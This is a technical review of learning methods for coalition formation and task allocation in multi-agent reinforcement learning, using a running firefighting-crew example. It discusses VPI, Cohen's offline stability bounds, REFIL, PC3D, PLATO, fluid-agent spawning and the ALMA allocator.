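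If crew 1 did one job with crew 3, a success would raise crew 1's estimate of the probability that crew 3 is skilled to 0.66 and the expected payoff to 6.6, so crew 1 would stay. A failure would lower the probability to 0.05, and crew 1 would go back to crew 2. Trying crew 3 lowers the expected payoff of the first job by 0.9 points but raises that of each later job from 5 to 5.66, so it is worth doing if at least two more jobs follow.

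Chalkiadakis and Boutilier put this trade-off into one equation:

$$Q_i(C, \alpha, d, B_i) = \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid C, \alpha, B_i)\,\bigl[\, r_i R(o) + \gamma V_i(B_i^{o,\alpha}) \,\bigr]$$

Here $d$ lists the payoffs the members demanded, $r_i$ is agent $i$'s resulting share, and $B_i^{o,\alpha}$ is the agent's belief after seeing the outcome. The value $V_i$ is an average over all the agreements that negotiation might produce, rather than the value of the best action as in Q-learning, because crew 1 can't work with a partner that refuses.

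Solving the equation exactly is infeasible for all but tiny teams. The most successful shortcut in the experiments, VPI (value of perfect information), estimates what an agent would gain if one job fully revealed its partners' types. Crew 1 would gain 9 − 5 = 4 points if crew 3 turned out to be skilled, and nothing otherwise, since crew 1 would return to crew 2. The expected gain is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Adding this to 4.1 gives 5.3, which is more than 5, so crew 1 tries crew 3. VPI overstates how much an agent learns from one job and doesn't account for how many jobs remain, but it doesn't require a forecast of future negotiations.

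The experiments compare VPI with four alternatives. Myopic agents consider only the next job, and lookahead agents also estimate how good their position will be after it. A hybrid combines lookahead with VPI, and a fourth kind of agent treats the most probable types as certain. In the first test, ten agents form companies to bid for software projects. They know who is a programmer, an interface designer or a systems engineer, but not how good anyone is. Over 500 rounds, VPI agents that started with uniform beliefs earned 67% of what fully informed agents earned, and those that started with misleading beliefs earned 76.6%. No other method got above 51.7%.

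Misleading beliefs did no harm, which is less surprising given that they still gave an agent's true quality a probability of about 0.3, close to the 0.25 to 0.33 it gets from uniform beliefs over three or four quality levels. The scoring also favours fast learners. With the discount factor of 0.985 that Chalkiadakis and Boutilier use, the first 200 rounds carry about 95% of the weight. By the last rounds, the lookahead agents were earning about as much as the others, so VPI's advantage in this test was mainly that its agents lost less while they learned. They often remained unsure of their partners' types, because finding out more wasn't worth the reward they would have given up.

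In the second test, five bandits alternate between two kinds of petty crime for 400 rounds and then move on to train robbery for the last 100. The robbery has an 85% chance of a big payoff if the Good, the Bad and the Ugly work together, but they must already have identified one another. VPI agents collected 154,572 points in the last 100 rounds, myopic agents 66,051 and lookahead agents 5,651. The lookahead agents did badly because they planned as if the current crime would come up again. Beliefs about the bandits' abilities carried over to the robbery, whereas a table of coalition values learned from petty crime would have been useless.

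The method requires someone to supply $\Pr(o \mid \alpha, t_C)$, the rule that links types to outcomes. *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (2026) works without types. It learns from a list of the coalitions active in each episode and one noisy reward per episode, and it assumes that only a few coalitions make a noticeable difference. This assumption suits a team with a few special partnerships but fits interchangeable agents poorly. If any three of 24 crews can put out the warehouse fire, 2,024 different trios matter equally.

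### Agents that have to find each other

Negotiation in these models takes no time or resources, and any agent can propose a coalition to any other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Coalition Formation Games* (Taywade, 2021) instead places agents at random on a grid. The agents start with no knowledge of one another and have to move around to find the others and learn how compatible they are. No central program assigns them to coalitions.

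In Taywade's first, simple approach, agents explore, record what they find and choose coalitions by fixed rules. In matching problems, where every coalition is a pair, it reached up to 95% of the best possible total. In a later study of marriage markets, the average was 84% of what a central algorithm with full information achieves. For larger coalitions, Taywade added "budding", in which a local procedure breaks up an existing coalition to form new ones, and this raised utilities overall. Budding is much like the split rule but needs some central control within the coalition.

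Taywade used reinforcement learning only for two-sided matching, in which agents learn their own preferences from noisy rewards. The resulting pairs were mostly stable and fair. This differs from the fire crews' problem because a pair never has to decide whether to admit a third member. Taywade did not study coalitions for tasks that need several skills, leaving them to future work. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already addressed larger teams by training self-interested agents to negotiate over who joins.

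### Learning from a fixed record

Sometimes agents can't experiment, as when a consulting firm has years of project reviews but doesn't want to risk a client on a trial team. Cohen (2026), in *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions*, studies how much such a record can establish about which divisions are Nash stable. Each agent picks one or more of $k$ "rooms", and the agents in a room form a coalition. An agent's utility is the sum of what it gets from each companion, and any two agents in a room value each other equally. Coalitions can overlap unless each agent is limited to one room.

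Cohen measures instability by the largest amount that any agent could gain by moving:

$$\text{Gap} = \max_i \bigl[\text{best utility } i \text{ could get by moving alone} - \text{current utility of } i\bigr]$$

A gap of zero means the division is Nash stable. The algorithm estimates every utility from past observations, with a margin of error that shrinks as more are collected. It then looks for the division with the smallest gap, using optimistic estimates of what each agent could get elsewhere and pessimistic estimates of what it gets now. If this gap is zero, the division is probably stable even if the estimates are somewhat off.

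No algorithm can make up for certain missing observations. Cohen gives an example with six agents and two rooms, in which room 1 had two, four or five occupants in every observation. Two games fit this record equally well. In one, the stable divisions have two or six agents in room 1, and in the other they have five. If an algorithm puts five agents in room 1 with probability $q$, the gap is at least $q$ in the first game and at least $1-q$ in the second, so in one of them it is at least a half, however long the record. Cohen concludes that the record must include every coalition size that could result when one agent leaves a stable division, and proves that under this condition the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$ for a record of $M$ observations.

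Covering different sizes makes sense only if utilities depend on size. In the example they must, because every pair of agents appears together in both rooms. If each pair had one fixed utility per room, the notes would already reveal every utility.

If utilities differ from pair to pair, covering the sizes isn't enough. Suppose the sixth agent never enters room 1 in the record, while the other five do so in every possible number. Three of those five always prefer room 1 and two always prefer room 2. The sixth agent belongs in room 1 if it gets on with the three there, and in room 2 if it doesn't. The record contains every required size but is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show where the sixth agent should go. Cohen's guarantee therefore has a further condition, that the record must also include the pairs a move would bring together. Records of random divisions satisfy both conditions,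 and Cohen's experiments found small gaps using synthetic records of that kind.

All this assumes that the record has a separate figure for each pair. If it has only each agent's total, it may not reveal how much each pair contributes. For example, an agent that always works with the same two companions and gets 0.6 in total might get 0.3 from each, or 0.9 from one and −0.3 from the other. Cohen proves that with totals alone, even a record that covers all the required sizes can leave a gap of at least 1/20. To avoid this, the record needs enough different combinations of companions for regression to separate their contributions.

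### Learning to search

Even with good estimates of $v$, a team must find a good coalition structure among an enormous number of possible ones. *BRIDGE* (Shi, Tran and colleagues, 2026) treats this search as a finite Markov decision process and trains a deep neural network to approximate the best structures.

The coalition structure graph gives a simple picture of such a process. Its nodes are the structures, arranged in levels by number of coalitions, and as *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (2024) explains, an edge joins two structures if splitting one coalition in two turns the first into the second. In the most basic design, the state would be the current structure $\pi$, and an action would follow an edge, by a split in one direction or a merge in the other. Writing $W(\pi)$ for the total value of a structure, the reward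 for a step could be the change in $W$. Over a search of $T$ steps without discounting, the rewards then add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl[W(\pi_{t+1}) - W(\pi_t)\bigr] = W(\pi_T) - W(\pi_0)$$

Maximising this sum means finding the best final structure, so a policy can take temporary losses that are forbidden under rules allowing only improving steps. In Apt and Radzik's four-agent game, the total-value rule gets stuck once agents 1 and 2 have merged. A trained policy can split them for a reward of −1 because merging agents 1 and 3 then brings a reward of 2.

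The space is still too large for a table to hold a value for every structure. With 24 agents, the grand coalition alone can split in two in 8,388,607 ways. A neural network can estimate values for structures it has never visited, if they resemble ones it has. Shi and colleagues also search an abstracted coalition space. A familiar abstraction keeps only the sizes of the coalitions, which shrinks the space enormously but hides differences between coalitions of the same size.

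Shi and colleagues report that their method approximates optimal structures well in one-shot games and in sequential games where the agents' interests partly conflict. They intend it as an alternative to exact solvers, which don't scale, and approximate solvers, which don't guarantee the quality of their answers. However, a neural network gives no proof that its answer is optimal. An exact solver can check the answer for a small team, but not for a large one, where the method is most needed.

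BRIDGE also has a version with two levels of learning. The upper level chooses the coalitions. At the lower level, individual agents have their own policies, and the results of those policies determine the coalition's value. As agents improve, the values change and the upper level can adjust. This fits multi-agent reinforcement learning much better than a fixed $v$, since a fire crew's value to a coalition depends on what it has learned to do there. But any two-level method risks abandoning a coalition too early. Three crews that have never worked together may fail at the warehouse at first, and if the upper level treats that result as their true value, it may stop sending them before they have had enough practice to succeed.

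*Adaptive Coalition Structure Generation*, by Cipolina Kun, Carlucho and Bullard, instead treats each state as a coalition that agents may join or decline. The agents learn to reach mutually beneficial deals without telling one another what a coalition is worth. The researchers tested the approach on a ridesharing game. Mak, Pearce and colleagues combine reinforcement learning with a neural network that estimates rewards to help logistics companies look for good partnerships. They describe their findings as early.

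### Coalitions of language models

Another way to choose coalitions without a table of values is to prompt a language model with a description of its options. Guo and colleagues, whose stability rates appear above, tested this with six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. They ran 400 episodes for each of six conditions. In each episode, the agents faced one question that required mathematics, factual knowledge or logic, and one agent could change coalition per round, for up to 30 rounds.

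Coalition value in this study comes from a formula. Guo and colleagues gave each agent a score between 0 and 1 for each of the three skills, estimated from small sets of benchmark questions. A coalition's value is the average of its best scores, less a coordination cost that grows with its size:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} \max_{i \in S} c_{ik} \;-\; 0.15\,|S|^{1.3}$$

Here $c_{ik}$ is agent $i$'s score for skill $k$, and each member receives an equal share of $v(S)$.

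With the published scores, every agent does best alone under this formula. An agent gets between 0.51 and 0.57 alone but at most 0.20 in a pair, because the six agents have similar skills and a second member adds much more cost than ability. The only Nash-stable structure is therefore six single agents, which also has the highest total value. Yet the average coalition in the main experiment had 2.1 members. Near-ties don't explain this, because the difference in payoff between being alone and in a pair is over 0.3, well above the error margins of 0.15 to 0.22 that Guo and colleagues estimated for these models.

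The way they tested stability partly explains this. At the end of an episode, they asked each model three times whether it would rather be in another coalition, and called the structure stable if no majority answer favoured a move. The reported 73.2% is therefore the share of episodes in which the models were content to stay, and it gives little evidence of whether they had found the coalitions with the highest value. Stability also rose along with consistency, the rate at which a model gave the same answer to the same question, which fits this reading. Consistency was 0.64 with ordinary prompts and 0.86 with the prompt that led the models through a comparison.

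The accuracy of each coalition's majority answer is the study's one measure of success that doesn't use the formula. Mixed teams scored 0.81, compared with 0.76 for teams of only GPT-4 and 0.74 for teams of only Claude 3, but the mixed teams were less stable than either. Whether current models would choose better coalitions is an open question.

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) considers the cost of using many models at once. A router starts with no agents and repeatedly adds the one that contributes most to the task, stopping when the next contribution would be worth less than the agent costs to run. In a simulation with eight candidates and no language models, the router reached 99.5% of the best possible net value with about two agents per task, compared with 38.8% when all eight were used.

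The rule works when each extra agent adds less than the one before. When Eslami broke that assumption or made the value estimates noisy, the result fell as low as 66%. In the warehouse fire, for example, one crew alone achieves nothing, so the router would not send the first crew and would never get to three. The router also picks a single coalition for each task, and Eslami leaves coalitions that change during a task to future work.

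### One division or a sequence of them

When a team regroups as it works, it collects rewards under each division, and each division affects what remains to be done, whereas a search for the best partition may go through hundreds of structures and use only the last. *Optimizing coalition formation for tasks with dynamically evolving rewards* models firefighting as a Markov decision process whose state includes the condition of the fires and whose actions send agents to them. Fires keep developing even if no coalition attends to them, the reward for putting one out falls with delay, and coalitions can reorganise while they work.

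Suppose the warehouse fire takes 12 crew-hours of work and needs at least three crews throughout, while the shed fire takes two crew-hours. If three crews go to the warehouse and one to the shed, the shed fire is out after two hours and the warehouse fire after four. If the fourth crew could join the others the moment the shed fire is out, the warehouse fire would be out after three and a half hours. No fixed division of the crews puts out both fires that quickly. If the drive takes half an hour, the team finishes in just over three hours and 37 minutes, but if it takes two hours, the fourth crew arrives just as the warehouse fire goes out.

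## Policies that read a changing list of agents and objects

Every regrouping changes which agents and objects each agent can see, and an ordinary neural network can't handle a list whose length changes. For example, when the fourth crew reaches the warehouse, each crew already there sees one more teammate, and the new arrival can no longer see the shed.

Suppose five numbers describe each crew or fire. Four crews and two fires then give the network 30 inputs, each with its own learned weights. A fifth crew would add five numbers for which the network has no weights. A common remedy is padding, which reserves slots for the largest possible team and fills the empty ones with zeros. But training rarely corrects the weights of a slot that is usually empty, and a zero can mean either that a crew is absent or that its distance is zero. The order of the slots also matters when it shouldn't. Swapping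 crews 2 and 3 changes the input even though nothing has changed at the fire, and nine teammates can be listed in 362,880 orders.

Iqbal and colleagues point out that QMIX requires fixed sizes in three places. Each agent's network and the networks that generate the mixing weights need inputs of fixed length, and the mixing network needs a fixed number of agents.

### Attention over entities

Attention avoids fixed slots by applying the same weights to every entity and then taking a weighted average. A small network first turns each entity's features into a vector $x_e$, called its embedding. Three learned matrices then produce a query $q_a = W^Q x_a$ for the agent that is looking, and a key $k_e = W^K x_e$ and a value $v_e = W^V x_e$ for each entity. The query and key determine how relevant the entity is, and the value holds what the agent will take from it:

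$$z_{ae} = \begin{cases} q_a \cdot k_e / \sqrt{h} & \text{if } \mu(s^a, s^e) = 1 \\ -\infty & \text{if } \mu(s^a, s^e) = 0 \end{cases} \qquad w_{ae} = \frac{\exp(z_{ae})}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_{aj})} \qquad o_a = \sum_e w_{ae}\, v_e$$

Here $h$ is the length of the key vectors and $\mu$ is the observation mask. A hidden entity gets a score of minus infinity, so its weight is exactly zero. The output $o_a$ has the same length for any number of entities and doesn't depend on their order.

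For example, crew 1 is at the warehouse and sees itself, crew 2 and the warehouse fire, but not the shed. The scores below are made up.

| Entity | Score | Weight | Weight after crew 2 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew 1 (itself) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Crew 2 | 1 | 0.24 | none |
| Warehouse | 2 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Shed (hidden) | −∞ | 0 | 0 |

If each crew's value vector is (1, 0) and the warehouse's is (0, 3), the output is (0.33, 2.00) with crew 2 present and (0.12, 2.64) without it. The remaining attention weights grow so that they still sum to 1, and the network needs no new parameters or retraining.

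A weighted average is a poor way to count, which matters when a fire needs three crews. As more crews identical to crew 2 are added, the first output number rises from 0.12 with one crew to 0.33 with two, 0.47 with three and 0.55 with four. Later layers can still separate these values, but the steps get smaller. Duplicating every entity in the list, including the fire, wouldn't change the output.

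Iqbal and colleagues allow only one attention layer in the part of the network that agents use to choose actions. With two layers, crew 1 could learn about a fire it can't see, because by the second layer crew 2's vector would contain information about that fire. After the attention layer, a recurrent unit carries forward information from earlier steps, and a final layer gives an estimate for each action.

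Attention also lets the mixing network handle a changing number of agents. The attention layer takes one query per agent and produces one row of 32 mixing weights for each, so four crews get four rows. The mixing network needs no observation mask because it runs only during training.

### Practice with imaginary subgroups

A network that accepts any list won't necessarily act well on an unfamiliar one. REFIL, a randomised factorisation method published by Iqbal and colleagues in 2021, prepares agents for unfamiliar lists by randomly splitting each episode's entities into two sets. It draws a probability $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then puts each entity in the first set with probability $p$ and otherwise in the second. This makes all set sizes equally likely. With four crews and two fires, all six entities end up in one set in two out of seven episodes on average.

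Take the earlier example of a split, with crews 1 and 4 in the shed's set and crews 2 and 3 in the warehouse's. Crew 4 is out of the others' sight, so combining the split with the observation mask gives these lists:

| Crew | Visible entities in its own set | Visible entities in the other set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | crew 1 | crews 2 and 3, warehouse |
| 2 | crews 2 and 3, warehouse | crew 1 |
| 3 | crews 2 and 3, warehouse | crew 1 |
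| 4 | crew 4, shed | none |

The agent's network runs once on each list. This gives a within-set estimate $Q_I^a$ and a between-set estimate $Q_O^a$, so $n$ agents produce $2n$ estimates. A mixing network $g$, whose weights depend on the full state $s$, combines them into a second prediction of the team's return:

$$Q_{aux} = g\bigl(Q_I^1, \dots, Q_I^n,\; Q_O^1, \dots, Q_O^n;\; s\bigr)$$

Training minimises a blend of two errors:

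$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_Q + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

The first term is the ordinary QMIX error, computed from the agents' full lists, and the second is the error of $Q_{aux}$ against the same target. Iqbal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. The two extra passes through the network raised the time for ten million StarCraft steps from about 16 hours to 24.

In the example, crew 2's within-set list is the same as it would be in a real episode with two crews and one fire. The network therefore practices on the inputs of a smaller team, even if no real episode has that team. New scenes also contain familiar parts. A team of seven may be new to an agent that has already learned to predict from two crews beside a burning building, and the agent can use what it learned there when the same group appears within the larger team.

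However, the target return still comes from the real episode, in which crew 1 was also at the warehouse and the fire went out. Two crews alone would have failed. $Q_I$ therefore doesn't estimate what crews 2 and 3 could achieve by themselves, and it shouldn't be read as the coalition value $v(\{2,3\})$. The between-set estimates and the mixing network have to account for crew 1.

Iqbal and colleagues first tested REFIL in a game where the researchers knew which agents mattered to each other. The game places eight agents at random in a ring of six cells and assigns each agent one of two colours. Agents can stay or move one cell in either direction, and all agents of the same colour must gather in one cell. The team gains 2.5 points when all agents of a colour are together, loses 2.5 if they separate again, and loses 0.1 per step. Every agent sees everything but can safely ignore agents of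 the other colour.

The experiment compared four ways of training, with 12 runs of each. The first, a plain attention version of QMIX, had no auxiliary term. The second used the two colours, the correct division, as its sets and did not do significantly better than the first. The third, REFIL, used random sets and did better than the second. The fourth drew random subsets from within each colour and did best in the 2020 preprint.

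Knowing the true division helped only in combination with random subsets. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that randomness lets agents share experience across colour assignments. Two agents of the same colour in neighbouring cells are in much the same situation whatever colours the other six have, and random sets sometimes isolate that pair. The correct sets isolate it much less often because they always include every agent of the colour. This result comes from one small game with full visibility, but it is a reason to doubt that a team's actual coalitions are the best groups to train with.

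The StarCraft tests used battles between equal teams of three to eight units, with the mix of unit types changing from episode to episode. One set of battles had Zealots and Stalkers, another had those plus up to two Colossi, and a third had Marines and Marauders with up to two healing units. REFIL won more often than every alternative in all three sets, over six runs each. Versions that replaced attention with a plain average, or added the estimates instead of mixing them, did poorly. Agents trained only on imaginary sets ($\lambda = 1$) learned almost nothing, probably because they still had to act on full lists.

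### Team sizes that training left out

REFIL's agents met the same range of team sizes in training and in testing. A harder test is to train on some sizes and play others. *RACA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) ran such a test with a method that combines attention over teammates with a graph of which agents see each other that the mixing network also uses. Its agents trained as five Marines against six, then played as six against six, and won more often than QMIX and other methods with attention added. However, the new battle was also easier, since Chen and colleagues class the uneven battle as hard and the even one as easy.

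Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, went further, from three units per side to nine, and compared attention with a flat network that has fixed, padded slots. The win rates, in per cent, are averages over five training runs, or three for direct training at six against six:

| Battle | Attention, trained at this size | Attention, trained at 3 v 3 | Flat, trained at this size | Flat, trained at 3 v 3 |
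|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 v 3 | 79.4 | same | 48.0 | same |
| 6 v 6 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 36.3 | 8.4 |
| 9 v 9 | 11.0 | 22.4 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

At nine against nine, the attention policy trained on the small battle did twice as well as one trained directly on the large battle. This gain is less impressive because direct training had largely failed at that size. At six against six, where direct training worked better, the transferred policy won far less often than the directly trained one. The flat network transferred worse than the attention policy at both sizes.

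Padding explains part of the flat network's weakness. When Hong filled the empty slots with random noise instead of zeros, the flat network's win rate at three against three rose from 46.0% to 56.7%, closing about a third of the gap to the masked attention policy. The contents of the empty slots hardly affected the masked attention policy.

Akman and Kucharski (2026) argue in *PC3D* that a network able to read any team isn't enough if only the critic has it. The critic is a second network that estimates the team's return during training to guide the policy, but agents act without it. In their tests, each agent's input has a fixed length, and in one task it covers only the three nearest teammates and landmarks. The agent has to work out from its history what sort of team it is in.

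PC3D's critic uses attention to compress all the agents' observations into a few summary vectors, then weights these differently for each agent to form a personal summary. Through distillation, the agent's policy network learns to predict this summary from the agent's own history, and how much to rely on that prediction. After training, agents need neither the critic nor any communication, unlike in COPA, where a coach with a full view sends strategies to the players.

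These are average returns over five runs on larger teams than any in training:

| Method | Covering landmarks | Foraging (× 100) | Warehouse robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent learns alone | −103.4 | 8.24 | 6.17 |
| Critic with padded input | −86.1 | 7.91 | 2.77 |
| Critic that reads a set | −84.4 | 8.40 | 5.67 |
| PC3D without distillation | −80.7 | 8.97 | 6.14 |
| PC3D | −79.2 | 8.98 | 7.73 |

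The set-reading critic beat the padded one in every environment, though in the warehouse it did no better than agents learning alone. Distillation made almost no difference in foraging. Its largest gain was in the warehouse, but the spread between runs there was almost three points, so five runs are too few to tell whether the gain is real. Akman and Kucharski keep the team fixed within each episode and leave mid-episode changes to future work.

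Other recent work also aims to avoid retraining for every team size. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) merges the observations of all other agents into one input channel, so that copies of a trained policy can run in a team of any size. Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, trained six agents with attention to share a resource fairly even when some teammates grab it at every turn. The same policy ran in teams of 12 and 24, but did worse there when competing claims destroyed most of the resource.

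### Fires that appear and crews that leave

A changing list also affects what agents can do. In Iqbal and colleagues' StarCraft battles, each enemy gets a numbered tag. The network can read a list of any length, but it has a fixed maximum number of attack actions, one per tag.

Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *PLATO*, remove that limit with a pointer policy, which scores each fire now burning and chooses among them:

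$$u_x = \mathbf{v}^\top \tanh(W_K k_x + W_q q), \qquad \Pr(\text{fight fire } x) = \frac{\exp(u_x)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(u_{x'})}$$

The key $k_x$ describes fire $x$, and the query $q$ summarises the team. $W_K$, $W_q$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are learned, and the sum includes an option to do nothing. Each new fire adds one score. The query comes from the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of the agents' features, which makes it even worse at counting than attention. For example, these four values are the same for two identical crews as for four.

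The firefighters stand at fixed positions on a grid, leave when they run out of suppressant and return after refilling. Putting out a fire of size $s$ earns $2^s$ points, and letting it burn out loses the same number. On a 4 × 4 grid where fires both spread and ignited at random, PLATO averaged 149 points per episode. The best of the other learned methods averaged 74, less than the 81 from a simple rule of fighting the strongest fire in range. With no new fires and unlimited suppressant, all the learned methods did about equally well.

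Transfer was less reliable. PLATO scored highest in all three conditions with changing fires when it was trained on a 3 × 3 grid and tested on a 5 × 5 grid. But when it was trained on a 2 × 3 grid and tested on a 3 × 3 grid in the hardest condition, it scored 5 points while two older methods scored 25 and 27. Saleh Abadi and colleagues prove that their networks are well defined for any number of agents and tasks, so the networks always produce an output, but that output can be bad. These transfer tests also changed the fires but not the team.

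PLATO assumes that agents see every fire and teammate. *TANDEM* (2026) models the partially observed case as a Dec-POMDP in which the current tasks are part of the state and determine which actions are available. Agents in that model leave only when they have to, for instance when their suppressant runs out.

### Agents that create agents

In all these systems, something outside the policy decides how many agents there are. Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026), in *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the agents a say. Their model starts with all $N$ agents that could ever exist and adds an alive function:

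$$\mathcal{L}: \mathcal{S} \to 2^{\mathcal{I}}, \qquad \mathcal{I} = \{1, \dots, N\}$$

For each state $s$, $\mathcal{L}(s)$ is the set of agents alive, and only they act. One of their actions, spawn, adds another agent unless all $N$ are already alive.

They state that every such game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Their proof gives each agent that doesn't yet exist a single "do nothing" action and a reward of zero. This fixes the number of players, much as padding fixes the size of a network's input, and Fink's 1964 theorem then guarantees an equilibrium in policies without memory. But those policies depend on the full state, whereas agents in the model see only partial observations. The proof therefore holds for fully observed games but doesn't establish the general claim.

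A second theorem covers games with a time limit in which every agent sees all past actions and remembers its own observations. These games have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which remains an equilibrium in every part of the game that forms a complete game in itself. If agents have private information, there may be few such parts, and the theorem then adds little. Neither theorem implies that an equilibrium is good for the team or that learning will find it.

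In the predator-prey experiments, on a 21 × 21 grid with 42 prey, the team starts with two predators and can grow to ten by spawning more. Each capture earns 5 points, shared equally among all living predators, and the team loses 10 points for each predator it adds. Adding a third predator benefits each of the first two only if captures rise by more than half. The team as a whole benefits from any rise worth more than the points deducted. Teams trained with VDN, which learns the team's total return, settled on spawning about six new predators, while agents trained to maximise their own returns had little reason to spawn.

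Sharma and colleagues then varied the number of prey between 20 and 80 on a larger grid. Small fixed teams did well when prey were scarce, and large ones did well when prey were plentiful. The team that chose its own size came close to the best fixed team each time.

Agents can also choose whom to add. In a foraging game, agents of levels 1 and 2 face food of levels 2 to 5, and they can lift an item only if their combined level is at least as high as the item's. An agent can spawn a new agent, which inherits its level. The team needs only one spawn to collect everything if the level-2 agent does it, since 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and three of the four algorithms learned to do this. In a third game, a lone agent walked to the goal when a gate was open, and spawned a partner to help it cross a row of puddles when the gate was shut.

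None of these networks used attention. The foraging agents read a fixed input of 38 numbers, with slots for four agents and a flag for whether each is alive. To train the networks for different team sizes, Sharma and colleagues randomised both the starting team and the maximum size. They studied only creating agents and left removing them to future work.

### Why the list doesn't choose the split

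An entity-based policy can still be used after a group splits. When crew 4 is alone with the shed, its policy reads a short list of agents and objects, perhaps much like lists used in training. Getting crew 4 to go there is a separate problem, and treating all agents alike makes it harder. If four identical crews leave the same station with the same information and the same network, and each takes the action with the highest estimated value, all four go to the same fire.

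Choosing at random helps somewhat. If each crew picks the warehouse with probability 3/4, exactly three go there with probability

$$4 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.42$$

No other probability does better if the crews choose independently. They can do better if they differ in some way, such as in their positions or what they have seen on the way, or if a controller assigns them, as ALMA's does before it hides the entities outside each agent's subtask. ID numbers also break the tie, but they bring back the problem with fixed slots. For example, if training teaches crew 4 to take the shed, the shed burns down when crew 4 runs out of water.

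## A central controller that reassigns agents to subtasks

A central controller can stop identical firefighting crews from all driving to the same fire by assigning each crew to a fire. ALMA, which Iqbal and colleagues published in 2022, trains the controller and the agents at the same time. Every five steps in a firefighting game called SaveTheCity, and every three in StarCraft, the controller observes the whole environment and assigns each agent to one subtask. Between assignments, each agent chooses its own actions and sees only its subtask and the teammates who share it.

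Researchers had separated allocation from execution before ALMA. Iqbal and colleagues describe a 2009 method by Proper and Tadepalli that did not account for how the allocation might change later. Campbell and colleagues accounted for later changes in 2013, but assumed that agents already knew how to do the subtasks. Carion and colleagues made the same assumption in 2019. They learned part of the allocation problem, but left the final choice to a standard solver and had to specify how much each agent could contribute. ALMA learns both allocation and execution from experience.

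### Searching among allocations

ALMA's controller is a Q-learner whose action is a whole allocation $b$. Its value function $Q(s,b)$ estimates the total reward the team will get if it adopts allocation $b$ in state $s$. With four crews and two fires, the controller could score all 16 allocations. With eight StarCraft units and three enemy armies, there are $3^8$ = 6,561, and Q-learning has to find the best one every time the controller acts or computes a training target. ALMA therefore uses amortised Q-learning, which Van de Wiele and colleagues developed for very large sets of actions. A second network, the proposal network, learns to suggest promising allocations, and the controller scores only those.

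The proposal network assigns one agent at a time:

1. It computes a vector $g_i$ for each subtask $i$ from the subtask's entities, and a vector $h_a$ for each agent $a$.
2. It scores every subtask for the next agent and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\Pr(b_a = i \mid \text{earlier assignments}) = \frac{\exp(g_i \cdot h_a)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j \cdot h_a)}$$

3. It draws a subtask for the agent from these probabilities.
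4. It updates the vector of the chosen subtask to $g_i + f_u(g_i, h_a)$, where $f_u$ is a small learned network, and goes on to the next agent.

The update in the last step allows identical crews to get different orders. Suppose the warehouse scores 2 and the shed 0 for each of the first three crews, so each goes to the warehouse with probability 0.88. If the updates have lowered the warehouse's score to −2 once it has three crews, the fourth goes to the shed with probability 0.88. The network then proposes three crews for the warehouse and one for the shed with probability $0.88^4 \approx 0.60$. Identical crews choosing independently would split this way at most 42% of the time.

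ALMA draws 32 allocations in this way and picks the one with the highest $Q$, written $b^*$. The proposal network would add little in the fire crew example, because 32 random allocations would almost certainly include a good one. But in the largest StarCraft battles, 32 random allocations would cover less than 0.5% of the possibilities.

The proposal network trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{proposal}} = -\log f(b^* \mid s) - \lambda\, H(f)$$

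where $f(b \mid s)$ is the probability that the network proposes $b$. The first term makes the winning allocation more likely next time. The second rewards entropy $H$, a measure of how varied the proposals are, so that the network doesn't settle on one allocation too early. Its weight $\lambda$ is 0.01.

The value network has its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \bigl(y_t - Q(s_t, b_t)\bigr)^2, \qquad y_t = \sum_{n} r_{t+n} + \gamma\, \bar{Q}\bigl(s_{t+N},\, b^*(s_{t+N})\bigr)$$

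The sum is the team's reward over the $N$ steps until the next decision, and $\bar{Q}$ is an older copy of the network that keeps the target steady. The target includes the value of the next allocation, which a search for the single best coalition structure leaves out, so the controller can learn to choose a poor division now if it leads to a better one later.

Scoring whole allocations also avoids QMIX's difficulty with dividing a team, because the controller doesn't have to build its score from one estimate per agent. ALMA uses monotonic mixing only among agents on the same subtask.

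One weakness is that the proposal network learns from the best of its own proposals. If it never proposes a particular division of the agents, the controller can't learn how good that division is. During training, the controller therefore sometimes adopts a proposal without checking whether it scores highest, and sometimes reassigns individual agents at random. Iqbal and colleagues think smarter exploration would reduce the large differences they saw between training runs in SaveTheCity.

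### Values that stop at the edge of a subtask

Once the agents have their orders, each coalition learns from its own subtask's reward. Write $x_i$ for the local state of subtask $i$, which consists of the states of its entities and of the agents assigned to it, and $\mathbf{a}_i$ for those agents' joint action. ALMA learns

$$Q_i(x_i, \mathbf{a}_i) = r_i(x_i, \mathbf{a}_i) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\mathbf{a}'_i} Q_i(x'_i, \mathbf{a}'_i)\Bigr]$$

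This equation includes only what belongs to the subtask, and a mask in the network enforces this by hiding every other entity. Crew 4, at the shed, gets a list containing only itself and the shed, whether the city has two fires or twenty. If it has learned to put out a shed fire alone, it can use what it learned in any city with such a shed. The lists vary in length with the size of the coalition, so ALMA processes them with the same attention networks as REFIL.

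The equation is valid only if the subtasks don't affect one another. Formally, the probability of the next state must split into one factor per subtask:

$$P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) = \prod_i P_i(x'_i \mid x_i, \mathbf{a}_i)$$

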